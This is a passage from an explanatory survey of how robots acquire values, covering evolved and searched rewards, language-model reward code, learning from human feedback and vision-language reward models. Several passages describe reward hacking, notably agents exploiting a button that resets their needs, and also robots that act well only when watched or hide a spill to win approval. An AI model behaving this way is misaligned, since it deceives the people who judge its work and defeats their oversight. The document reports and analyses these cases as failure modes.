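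The ranking of the methods also varies between studies. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports that ICM consistently beat both random network distillation and Disagreement on DoorKey, a set of small grid puzzles. The studies used different learning programs as well as different tasks, so either could explain the reversal.

Competency's poor results need particular caution. Several of these methods teach an agent a set of distinct skills, but the test used only the world model and the recorded experience, not the skills. This is a reasonable way to find out which motivation gathers the best data for prediction, but it doesn't show which one produces the most capable agent. It also suits curiosity, which drives the agent towards what the model predicts badly. Keller and colleagues suggest letting the world model use the skills in future work. Their empowerment methods were also simplified, one-step versions,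 so the results provide little evidence about empowerment over longer horizons.

All of these tests were in simulation. The kitchen test was the closest to a household robot's work, with a simulated arm that could move a kettle, flip a light switch or open cabinets. None of the intrinsic motivations led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only Proto-RL had any success with the bottom burner, at 20%. Keller and colleagues caution that the kitchen results don't support a precise ranking, because they ran the methods with different versions of the software.

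### Combining values

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that each existing intrinsic motivation fails in a characteristic way and that some could make up for one another's weaknesses. Never Give Up is a small example. It combines two kinds of novelty, using random network distillation for the lifelong kind, and gained more on average than random network distillation alone.

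In 2010, Merrick proposed a broader combination, in which variables such as energy, heat and balance would compete with curiosity for control. She thought the crab's behaviour lacked structure partly because nothing it did affected its internal state. Neither her experiment nor the 2026 comparison included a bodily need, and a different kind of curiosity might work best for a robot that has to keep its battery charged while it explores.

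## Where do a robot's first values come from?

A robot can learn to value something new only through something it already values. The corridor robot values the green lamp because the lamp predicts charging. It did not learn to value charging this way, so something had to make charging rewarding before the robot learned anything.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, counts curiosity as an innate value. Some psychologists once thought animals became curious because exploring led to food and water, much as a robot could learn that exploring leads to docks. The paper sides with most psychologists, who rejected this explanation for two reasons. Children explore very soon after birth, before exploring could have brought them many meals. The appeal of exploring also lasts, whereas an acquired value fades when the thing it predicts stops coming.

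Roboticists have taken innate values from designers and from simulated evolution, and they have also had computers search for good rewards directly.

### What a designer fixes

A designer who assigns rewards to sensor readings decides which events count as good or bad and how much each counts relative to the others. Suppose the corridor robot receives a reward of 1 for docking, −0.1 for each bump and −0.01 for each step. A short route takes five steps and bumps the wall twice, while a clear route takes 15 steps. Ignoring discounting, the short route yields 1 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.75 and the clear one yields 0.85, so the robot learns to take the clear route. If the designer had set the bump at −0.03, the short route would yield 0.89 and the robot would learn to take it instead, bumping the wall on every trip.

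The robot still has to learn where the dock is, which lamp marks it and which routes are clear, but experience will not change the penalty for a bump.

Designers find it hard to set a robot's rewards. Elfwing (2007), in *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability*, explains that a robot's behaviour emerges from its interaction with its surroundings, and that a designer sees this interaction from a different perspective and can't easily predict it. A reward for docking alone is simple to specify, but a robot that starts far from the dock may search blindly for a very long time before it receives one. Rewards along the way would help, but the designer needs to know the task well to choose them. A built-in reward signal may also fail to capture what the designer intended.

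### Inheriting an evaluation

Simulated evolution can choose the values instead. In the classic example, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether simulated organisms could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. The organisms had no external reward or instruction about which actions were good.

Each organism had two neural networks. An action network chose what to do, and an evaluation network rated how good the current situation was. If the rating rose after an action, learning made that action more likely. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that evolution set the initial weights of both networks. An organism whose evaluation network rated harmful situations highly would learn to seek them out, and would probably leave few descendants.

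Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution were more successful at surviving to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. This is good evidence that useful values can arise without anyone writing them down, at least in a simulated world.

Ackley and Littman's organisms inherited something closer to a ready-made value function than to a reward. For the corridor robot, this would be like inheriting "green lamps are good" instead of "charging is good". The robot would not have to learn what the lamp signifies, but the inherited judgement would mislead it in a building where green lamps mark the fire exits. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) draw this distinction in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, contrasting Ackley and Littman's work with their own search for the basic rewards.

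Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that innate evaluations have to evolve along with the behaviours being evaluated. For example, a robot that can't yet climb a ramp gains nothing from valuing the dock at the top.

### Robots that evolve their own rewards

Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and Stefan Elfwing applied this idea to a physical robot, the Cyber Rodent. It is 22 cm long, weighs 1.75 kg, and has two wheels, a camera with an all-round view and several distance sensors. It can recharge from battery packs on the floor, and it can "mate" by exchanging software with another robot over an infrared link.

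Evolution needs a large population, but the researchers had only a few robots, so Elfwing made each robot host a group of virtual agents that took turns controlling its body. He developed the method in simulation and then transferred the evolved solutions to the real robots. No program ranked the agents. An agent could reproduce only by exchanging genes with an agent controlling another robot, and its chance of having offspring depended on its energy at the time. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya used this method to evolve reward functions together with settings for learning and for choosing between behaviours.

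*Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) describes a simulated experiment that ran for 40 generations. Each robot learned to forage and to mate by reinforcement learning, and a small network switched between the two based on what the robot saw and how full its battery was. The robot's genes contained the weights of this network and of the reward functions, as well as the learning settings. Evolution produced separate reward functions for seeing a battery pack and seeing another robot.

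Some colonies evolved two kinds of robot. *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies* (Elfwing and Doya, 2014) describes a "forager" that always goes for the battery when it sees both a battery and a potential mate, while a "tracker" follows the mate if its own energy is above a threshold. Doya and Taniguchi report that the two kinds had different genes and that the mixture was evolutionarily stable. So robots in the same world, under the same rules, evolved different values.

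The experiment on physical robots left less to evolution. In *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning*, Uchibe and Doya (2008) put three Cyber Rodents in a 6-by-5-metre field with many battery packs and four obstacles. They fixed the rewards for avoiding collisions, capturing batteries and mating. Evolution could add rewards for seeing batteries and other robots, and the rewards that evolved led the robots to approach both. After about 130 minutes, all three robots were collecting enough batteries to keep running.

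The fixed rewards acted as constraints that the robots had to satisfy while they pursued the evolved ones. These constraints were essential because a robot that maximised its evolved reward without them just wandered around. The values that kept the robots alive therefore came from the researchers, and evolution added a preference for sights that usually came before a battery or a mate. Darwin V learned something similar within a single lifetime.

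Evolution can also produce values that a designer would consider a mistake. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents had to maintain their energy to live longer and have more children. The first agents had random reward functions, and each child inherited its parent's reward function with small mutations. Rewards for food became positive, as expected. Some rewards for movement became slightly negative, but others became strongly positive, even though an agent that enjoys moving can waste energy and forage inefficiently.

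A shortcut is to write evolution's criterion directly into the reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives an agent 1 for every birth and −1 for every death, each multiplied by the agent's genetic similarity to the one that was born or died. If two agents with similarities of 1 and 0.5 are born and one with a similarity of 0.8 dies, the reward is 1 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. An agent that learns from such a reward can do worse than one that learns from something else, even though the reward measures exactly what evolution selects for.

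### The optimal-reward argument

Singh and colleagues distinguish fitness from reward, which engineers often treat as the same thing. Fitness is the designer's measure of success, such as the number of worms an agent eats in its lifetime, while reward is the signal the agent learns from. The optimal reward is the one that leads a particular learner to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

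In their foraging example, the agent lives for 10,000 steps on a 3-by-3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the agent can detect it only by standing on the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two.

The agent builds a model of its world from experience and always takes the action that looks best according to the model. It doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. Singh and colleagues gave it rewards of the form

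reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. An action last taken two steps ago has a recency term of 0.5, and one last taken 50 steps ago has a term of 0.98. The second part of the reward is therefore larger for actions the agent hasn't taken recently in that situation.

These are the average results over 200 environments:

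| Reward | a (eating) | b (not done lately) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating typically ate one worm and then got stuck. Its model predicted food where it had eaten before, so it kept planning to eat there again. But the new worm was in another corridor and would stay there until the agent ate it. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on variety as on eating. An agent with this reward ate about 375 times as many worms because it kept checking all three corridors.

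Part of this gap comes from a weak baseline. The agent acted at random only when several actions looked equally good, and occasional random actions would probably have kept the fitness-only agent from staying stuck. But the agent with the best reward also did nearly seven times as well as one that acted entirely at random, so systematic exploration clearly helped.

In one example from the 2009 paper, an agent gains fitness only by eating, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best fitness-based reward rewarded the agent less when it was thirsty than when it was not. The best gave a hungry agent −0.05 when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not. If the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, the agent drank so much that it had too little time to eat.

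In another example, an agent lived for 20,000 steps in a world with two boxes that contained food only in the second half of its life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box mildly attractive, so the agent spent the first half of its life "playing" with the boxes and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. The same kind of search produced both the motive for drinking, which an observer would call extrinsic, and the motive for opening boxes, which an observer would call intrinsic. Singh and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of motive differ only in how directly they contribute to fitness.

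### When the argument applies

In one sense, the argument is true by definition. The fitness-based reward is one of the candidates in the search, so the best candidate can't do worse than that reward. Whether another reward does much better depends on the learner's limitations.

The box-opening agent had too little time to learn everything from food alone. A reward for eating would lead it to the best behaviour if it had a long enough life in an unchanging world, a suitable learning method and complete information. The foraging agent lacked information, and more time wouldn't have fixed that. An agent that remembered which corridors it had checked would need only about nine steps per worm, and could eat more than 1,000 worms in its lifetime. The reward for variety partially substitutes for this memory, and adding the memory itself is probably better when the designer can do so.

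The result also depends on the environments having something in common. Every building the corridor robot might work in has walls, doors and some source of power, so a search can put values for these into the reward. The position of the dock differs between buildings, so the robot has to learn it.

The search can select only from the rewards that its designers make available. Singh and colleagues included the recency term because they expected it to encourage systematic exploration, and the search determined only its weight.

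### A searched reward on a new task

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested whether a reward found by search helps on a task that wasn't used in the search. The agents moved through small simulated rooms with keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent satisfied by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing something. Each need had a weight, a regrowth rate and an amount by which one event reduced it, so the search had to set 12 numbers. The reward was the fall in a drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory, and the agent received it in addition to the reward for completing the task.

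Metoyer compared a search that concentrates on the neighbourhood of earlier successes with one that draws candidates at random. Each tried 120 candidates on two training tasks. He then trained new agents on a third task with several doors, using 20 runs for each reward. The score is the average success rate over the whole of training:

| Reward | Score on the new task | Runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
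| Task reward only | 0.004 | 0 of 20 |
| Task reward plus novelty | 0.064 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0 of 20 |
| Best from guided search | 0.457 | 4 of 20 |
| Designed by hand for keys and locked doors | 0.768 | 20 of 20 |

The searched rewards helped, but the hand-designed one did much better, probably because Metoyer had specified which events mattered for the task. On one of the training tasks, where the same hand-designed reward used general events, it scored only 0.073, compared with 0.349 for the guided search. Task knowledge may not explain the whole advantage, though, because the need to open the door also grew back in the hand-designed reward but not in the searched one.

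Metoyer then gave the agents a button that had not existed during the search. Pressing it set all four needs to 0. Each need starts at 0.5 and adds its weight times the square of its level to the drive. The weights in the best reward found in the search add up to about 2.56, so pressing the button at the start gives a reward of 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64, which is the most an agent can get from its needs in a whole episode.

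With the button available, the score on a training task fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents that had no extra reward. The agents didn't press the button constantly, and late in training they pressed it less often than if they had acted at random. But one early press was enough to do damage, because the needs for picking up, dropping and opening things never increase again in this reward. After the press, picking up the key earned no extra reward until the next episode.

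The search could not penalise a weakness that never appeared in its training tasks. Metoyer recommends that designers add to those tasks any exploits they can anticipate, but this does not cover exploits that nobody anticipates.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can propose rewards that are not on any fixed list, because it can write them as program code. For a robot arm that has to open a door, it might write

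reward = −(distance from gripper to handle) + 2 × (angle of the door) − 0.01 × (motor force)

Eureka (2023), by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, uses a language model in an evolutionary search for reward functions. The model writes several, the system trains simulated robots with them, and the model writes new versions based on the results. Metoyer notes that Ma and colleagues reported that these rewards outperformed expert-written ones on most of their tasks. Because the language model has general knowledge about doors and handles, the search doesn't have to start from random numbers.

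Training a robot from scratch for every new version of its reward is wasteful, so *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024) starts each round from the previous round's best combination of reward and trained behaviour. It reports an average normalised improvement of 95.3% on a range of robot skills while using 89% of the data. ARM-FM (2025) has a language model divide a task into stages and write a reward for each, so the robot gets feedback before it finishes the whole task.

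These systems automate work that used to take a robotics engineer a lot of trial and error, but they still need a person to describe the task, and a developmental robot has no such task. A language model could write candidate rewards for such a robot, but someone would have to test each candidate on many tasks, as Singh and colleagues did with their environments. In 2026, Metoyer still searched a small space of needs without a language model, partly because 12 numbers are easy to interpret.

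### Cost, inspection and responsibility

The sources differ in what they cost and in how easily a person can check the result:

| Source of the values | Main cost | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Expert time for tuning | A short list of signals and prices |
| Simulated evolution | Many simulated lifetimes | Network weights and the behaviour they produce |
| Search over rewards | Many training runs | A few numbers, if the designer keeps the space small |
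| Language model | Training runs and calls to the model | Program code with named terms |

Most of the search can't be done on a physical robot because it would take too long. Metoyer's search used 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, which would take a single robot almost 100 years at one step per second. At the same speed, Singh and colleagues' box experiment would take about 34 years, even if the robot tried each of the 54,000 rewards for only one lifetime. A simulator makes these searches practical, but the resulting values are suited to the simulator.

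Being able to inspect a reward can help a designer predict failures. Before running the test, Metoyer predicted that the button would ruin learning, because he could calculate from the weights that pressing it would increase the total reward. This calculation would be much harder for an evolved network. Readable code also helps, but a reader can understand every line and still not foresee what a robot will do to maximise its total reward.

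When a robot is wired by hand, it is clear who is responsible for its objective. This is less obvious with the other methods, but people still make the important choices. Singh and colleagues decided that eating counted as fitness. Elfwing did not use a program to rank his agents, but he made reproduction depend on stored energy. Ackley and Littman built the world in which their organisms lived or died. Someone who uses a language model must describe the task and decide what counts as success.

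Doya and Taniguchi hope that starting from survival and reproduction would spare engineers from programming common sense, such as not destroying oneself or doing things that others hate. Robots seem likely to evolve to avoid destroying themselves, since a robot that does so leaves no copies. Whether they also avoid doing things that others hate depends on who controls the copying. For a software agent, Doya and Taniguchi define survival as continuing to be used and reproduction as the spread of its copies. If users can easily reject an agent they dislike, selection will favour agents that please them. Otherwise, it will favour whatever spreads, and the people who set up the competition will be responsible for the resulting values.

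## How can a robot take up values from people?

Robots can also learn what matters from the people they meet once they are in use. A person can praise a robot, frown at it, show it what to do, choose between two of its attempts, or say what they want. Some of these signals require much more inference than others. Pressing a "good" button gives the robot a number directly, but a robot that watches someone tidy a room has to work out what that person was trying to achieve.

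Like any acquired values, those a robot takes up from people depend on something innate. This can be a built-in response to praise and blame, as with SAIL's "good" and "bad" buttons, or a program that treats people's choices as evidence of what the robot should pursue.

Suppose an office worker praises the corridor robot whenever it pushes a box away from the fire door. The robot may come to prefer a clear fire door, or it may only predict that pushing boxes brings praise. Nobody can tell these apart early on, because in Q-learning the clear door gains value by predicting praise, just as the green lamp did by predicting the dock. If a box later blocks a second fire door that nobody ever checks, a robot that prefers clear fire doors will move it, but one that is after praise has no reason to, provided it can tell that nobody is watching.

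### Praise and blame

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested whether the way people give rewards matches the assumptions built into a learning program. They asked 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot used Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75.

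The players could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to show that the reward was about that object, though the learning program treated all rewards alike. All but one of the players taught Sophie the task.

The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many players used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Of the 18 players, 15 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it was empty on the shelf, before Sophie had done anything with it. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

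Q-learning wrongly treats such hints as feedback on the last action. If Sophie has just put down the spoon and a player gives the bowl a reward of 1 to mean "pick this up", the program credits the reward to putting down the spoon. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimated value of that action rises from 0 to at least 0.3. In a follow-up, also called *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the program so that it could use guidance, and report that Sophie then learned significantly better on several measures.

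The players also gave mostly positive rewards (69.8% on average). Most already did so in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that the players wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it.

Generous praise can discourage an agent that adds up future rewards from finishing a task. Suppose an agent baking a cake earns praise of 0.5 for every step it spends stirring and a single reward of 1 for finishing. At a discount factor of 0.75, stirring forever is worth 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 2, so the agent would earn more by stirring than by finishing the cake.

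### Predicting the trainer

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe a method built around a human trainer, called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A TAMER agent has no reward apart from the trainer's signals. It learns to predict how strongly the trainer would approve of each action in each situation, and normally takes the action with the highest prediction. In its simplest form, the update is

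new prediction = old prediction + step size × (trainer's signal − old prediction)

Suppose the corridor robot predicts an approval of 0.2 for pushing the box away from the fire door and 0.4 for driving past. It happens to push the box, and the office worker sends an approval of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for pushing rises to 0.6. This is higher than the prediction for driving past, so the robot will push the box next time too.

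TAMER doesn't add up future praise. The University of Texas at Austin describes it as using a discount of 0, which removes the incentive to keep stirring. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. This means the trainer has to look ahead. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) note that methods that seek long-term reward are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design.

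People also react with a delay. According to Knox and Stone, a trainer can label individual actions if they are several seconds apart, but not if the agent takes several actions per second. TAMER therefore divides the credit for a signal among recent actions.

Agents learn quickly with this method. Knox and Stone (2008) report in *TAMER* that their agent cleared an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, about 10 times faster than the best programs that learned without a person. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal later used the method to teach several behaviours to Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels, without changing the algorithm. Nexi used its distance and angle from a marker to learn when to turn, go forward or stay still, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement*.

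*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* extends TAMER to feedback on what Nexi is about to do, which suits how Sophie's players behaved. Such feedback also helps with hazards that a robot can't safely learn about by experience. If the robot signals that it intends to drive towards a staircase, a trainer can say "no" before it falls.

A TAMER agent learns to predict its trainer's approval. Its behaviour can continue after the approval stops, because the agent doesn't update its predictions when the trainer is silent. A Q-learning agent that treats silence as a reward of 0 would gradually lose the habit. At Sophie's learning rate, and with no other reward to expect, a value estimate of 1 would fall to about 0.08 after seven repetitions without praise.

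A TAMER robot might clear the fire door that nobody checks. If its sensors can't detect whether anyone is watching, it will predict the same praise there as at the door people do check, and clear both. This would look like caring about fire doors, but it depends on the robot being unable to detect observers. If the same robot had a camera that could recognise people, it could learn to clear doors only when someone is watching.

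### A caregiver's face

A person can train a robot by smiling or frowning instead of pressing a button, and *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies facial expressions as a training signal for TAMER. The robot then has to recognise the expression and work out what caused it. Infants face the same problem in social referencing, when they check a parent's face before approaching something unfamiliar.

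Errors in recognising expressions tend to average out. If the robot counts a smile as 1 and a frown as −1, and reads the face correctly 80% of the time, something that always makes the parent smile gets an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The robot will still learn to approach it, but more slowly.

Errors about what caused a parent's reaction are harder to correct. Suppose the parent frowns whenever the robot gets near the staircase, but the robot's camera is pointing at a rug in front of the stairs. More frowns will only strengthen its aversion to the rug. To avoid this, the robot has to follow the parent's gaze as well as read their face.

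*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns from people's faces whom to approach. Its designer has given it an energy need and a social need, which it satisfies by being next to a smiling person. The people it visits smile during the day but are asleep at night. By comparing eight trips, the robot works out that visiting people is worthwhile by day but not by night.

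This robot has learned when to approach people, but it still values only their smiles. It would get no reward from someone who liked its company without smiling. Visiting a sleeping person also scores 0 instead of a negative number, so the robot isn't penalized for waking people up.

### Demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what to do, for instance by steering it with a remote control. Copying the person's actions is not much help in a building with a different layout. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstration. Knox and Stone describe a version called apprenticeship learning, in which the program learns a reward function from a period of human control and the agent then trains on that reward.

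In the previous section, where each bump cost the corridor robot 0.1, a short route with two bumps scored 0.75 and a longer, clear route scored 0.85. Inverse reinforcement learning runs this calculation backwards, from the routes people choose to the rewards. A common assumption is that people usually choose better routes but sometimes don't:

probability of a route = e^(β × its reward) ÷ the sum of e^(β × reward) over all available routes

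The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better route. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. When it is 10, the person takes the clear route with a probability of e^8.5 ÷ (e^8.5 + e^7.5), or about 73%.

Now suppose the robot doesn't know how much people mind bumps, and sees someone take the clear route on 73 trips out of 100. If it assumes a β of 10 and the usual cost for steps, it calculates that a bump costs 0.1. If it assumes a β of 1, it gets 0.55. The same trips could come from a careful driver who slightly dislikes bumps or a careless driver who dislikes them a lot.

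Many other reward functions fit the same behaviour:

- Adding 5 to the reward of both routes changes none of the probabilities.
- If the person always takes the clear route, any cost above 0.05 per bump makes that route the better one, whether the cost is 0.06 or 100.
- If the clear route also passes a window, the person may be choosing the view and not mind bumps at all.

These differences matter once the robot goes somewhere new. Suppose the only way to a dock is through a narrow doorway where the robot will certainly bump once. If the penalty for a bump is 0.1, the robot will go through, but if it is 100, the robot will let its battery run out. More demonstrations of the same trip won't show which penalty is right, but demonstrations in other buildings might, for example where the clear route has no window.

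A reward learned this way is closer to a value than TAMER's predictions are. A robot that has learned a penalty for bumps can plan routes that nobody has shown it, without anyone watching, and can sometimes do better than its teacher. Whether it clears the unseen fire door depends on the inputs to the reward function. If the only input is the state of the door, the reward applies whether or not anyone sees the door, but if the inputs include the person's reaction, the robot may still be seeking approval.

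### Comparisons

Some tasks are too hard for a person to demonstrate. Knox and Stone give the examples of a robot with too many moving parts for a simple controller, and a helicopter that only an expert can fly. They add that people can often still judge how well an agent is doing. In preference learning, the person watches two attempts and says which is better. The usual formula is

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

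With two options and a β of 1, this is the same formula as for demonstrations, but here the robot observes exactly which alternative the person turned down.

Suppose a robot brings someone a cup of tea twice. In attempt A it is slow but spills nothing, and in B it is quick but spills some. Both attempts start with a reward of 0, so the formula predicts a 50% chance that the person will prefer A. The person picks A. A standard learning rule then raises A's reward and lowers B's, each by the learning rate times the predicted probability that the person would pick B. At a learning rate of 1, A's reward rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5, and the predicted chance that the person prefers A becomes 73%. If the person picks A again, it rises to about 82%.

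The gap between the rewards would keep growing as long as the person kept choosing A, even if they only slightly preferred it. If seven out of 10 people preferred A, the gap would settle at ln(7 ÷ 3), or about 0.85. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose, not how much they care, so a robot could treat a trivial but unanimous preference as more important than a serious matter on which people disagree.

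As with demonstrations, adding the same number to every reward changes nothing. Knox and Stone similarly note that in TAMER, any two models that rank the available actions in the same order lead to the same behaviour.

A person comparing a robot's attempts can also judge only what they can see. If the robot hides a spill under a saucer, the person may prefer that attempt, and the learned reward will then favour hiding spills. The robot has then learned to predict approval, even though nobody pressed a button to reward it.

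### Reward models that watch the robot

Asking a person to judge thousands of attempts is slow, so many roboticists now use a vision-language model instead, which is a neural network that takes in images and text. Given an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and a video of the robot, the model estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. The approach is common enough to have its own survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026).

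One way to turn the estimate into a reward is to give the robot a reward equal to each increase. If the estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 when the gripper closes on the cup, the robot receives 0.4. If the gripper misses the cup but the model's estimate still rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the robot receives the same reward.

According to *D&A* (2026), existing systems for scoring a robot's attempts often report progress in failed ones, either because they assume that the attempt will succeed or because they rank the frames of a video only against each other. *D&A* proposes having the model describe what happened in words and write down what success would look like before it gives a score. The paper claims that this works at least as well as models specially trained to give rewards, and needs no further training.

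*RoboReward* (2026) compares 22 models. Each watched a robot's complete attempt at a task and rated the result from 1 to 5. These are the average errors of five of them:

| Model | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 |

RoboReward 8B, which the researchers trained on rated examples of robot attempts, did best, but GPT-5 mini, a general model, was only 0.026 points behind. Training on robot data also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Google DeepMind trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on such data, partly so that it could estimate progress, and it came 11th.

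An average error of 0.665 is useful but far from precise. A program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2 if all five ratings were equally common. RoboReward 8B did worse than that on one set of videos showing a two-armed robot, with an error of 1.394. On another set it ranked eighth with an error of 0.890, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest error, 0.495. So a builder has to test a reward model on the robot in question rather than choose one by its overall ranking.

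Smaller models can also struggle with the format of the answer. An earlier method, GVL, shows a model the frames of a video in shuffled order and has it give a progress figure for each. GVL works much better with Gemini than with open models. *TOPReward* (2026) argues that GVL's task is a poor measure of how well a model understands video, because it also requires the model to follow complicated instructions and handle numbers. TOPReward instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible words to calculate how strongly the video so far suggests that the robot has completed the instruction.

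Videos of experts can make a model look better than it is, because progress in them rises steadily and a program that merely counted frames would match it almost perfectly. *ROVER* (2025) found that progress estimates became less accurate as videos contained more moments that an expert would have avoided. Newer tests therefore include mistakes. The benchmark in *HELP* (2026) contains failed grasps, wrong objects, drops and second attempts, and models must classify whether the robot's situation improved, worsened or stayed the same between marked frames. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) provides another such benchmark.

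These systems don't need anyone to approve of the robot's actions as it works, but the value they supply lasts only as long as the instruction. Given the instruction "keep the fire doors clear", a good model would score the robot's work at every door the robot films. If the instruction changed to "stack the boxes against the fire door", the same model would reward blocking the exit. The model measures whether the robot follows the instruction, and the person who gives the instruction still decides what is worth doing.

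### Giving a curious robot a purpose

A developmental robot also learns without instruction. If only curiosity guides it, it may spend months mastering things that nobody needs, or learn in unwelcome ways, such as by searching through someone's bag. Baldassarre and colleagues propose steering the robot with a purpose, meaning what a designer or user wants from it. They developed the idea in PILLAR-Robots, an EU-funded research project.

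The robot represents a purpose internally as a desire. A need is a desire that a designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged, and a mission is one that the robot learns from a user. In the terms used so far, needs are innate values and missions are acquired ones. Both are general. For example, the mission "fruit sorted into containers" applies in any kitchen, but in a particular kitchen the robot has to turn it into a goal, such as apples in the basket and pears in the bowl.

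Each outcome in the robot's mission should have the same importance that the user gives to the matching outcome in the purpose. For example, if the user assigns a utility of 1 to having two apples in the basket and 0.5 to having one, the mission should contain the same numbers. Making the mission match the purpose is called the alignment problem, and finding the right goals in each new place is called the grounding problem.

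Baldassarre and colleagues describe three ways to align a mission. A designer can build in the purpose, the robot can infer it from examples of the desired result, or the user can state it in words. Stating it seems easiest because the same sentence can be both the purpose and the mission, but the user and the robot may understand that sentence differently.

A robot's success can be judged by two standards. Some users need the robot to reliably produce any one result that fits their purpose, while others need it to produce all of them so that they can choose later. If four arrangements of fruit would fit, and the robot's success rates for them are 0.9, 0.5, 0 and 0, it scores 0.9 by the easier standard, which counts only its best rate, and 0.35 by the stricter one, which averages all four. The stricter standard suits a developmental robot better because its later tasks are unknown.

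The example of the robot that likes smiles shows how a user might revise a purpose. The user adds a mission to visit people by day, worth 1 per visit. But the robot keeps visiting at night too, because nothing discourages it. The user then adds a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night and a penalty of 10 for visiting people at night. A trip that includes both recharging and visiting at night now scores −9 on the robot's mission.

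The user had to notice the night visits before adding the penalty, and will have to notice the next problem too. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers define value alignment inconsistently. They propose treating it as an ongoing process between people and machines, which fits this example. Knox and Stone had similarly suspected that trainers expect more from an agent as it improves.

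The numbers in this example are invented. The framework doesn't specify how a robot should learn a mission, but Baldassarre and colleagues say the learning needs a built-in criterion to guide it, such as a need that drives the robot to find out what the user wants.

### A test of purpose

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested part of the framework on a simulated Kuka robot arm surrounded by three cubes and two boxes. A user gave a spoken instruction such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". Software turned the speech into text, a second program listed the objects in view, and a language model picked out the relevant ones.

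The robot then explored, starting with its arm near a relevant object. Its reward had three equally weighted parts: novelty, being within 15 cm of the object, and having lifted it by at least 5 cm. The last two are tied to the purpose and, unlike novelty, don't fade as the robot learns. For example, if a lift has become familiar and its novelty is only 0.1, the average of the three parts is still (0.1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.7.

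After exploring, the robot received 24 goals as pictures, which showed postures to adopt or cubes to reach for, push or put in a box. It did clearly better with the relevant cube than two robots that had explored without a purpose. It learned to pick up that cube and place it in a box, which the other two didn't begin to learn. The tradeoff was that it did somewhat worse with the other cube.

This is reasonable evidence that a purpose can focus a curious robot, but most of the conditions had only three training runs. The comparison also lacks a robot rewarded for lifting any cube. Putting a cube in a box is mostly a matter of lifting it, so that reward may have mattered more than the focus on one colour. The language model's task was easy enough that a simple search for the word "blue" might have worked as well. Cartoni and colleagues leave tests on physical robots, and purposes that change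 over time, to future work.

The robot took few of its values from its user in this test. The user chose the colour, but the designers decided that being near objects and lifting them was worthwhile. If the user had said "keep the blue cube safe", the robot would presumably have received the same reward for picking it up.

### From approval to needs

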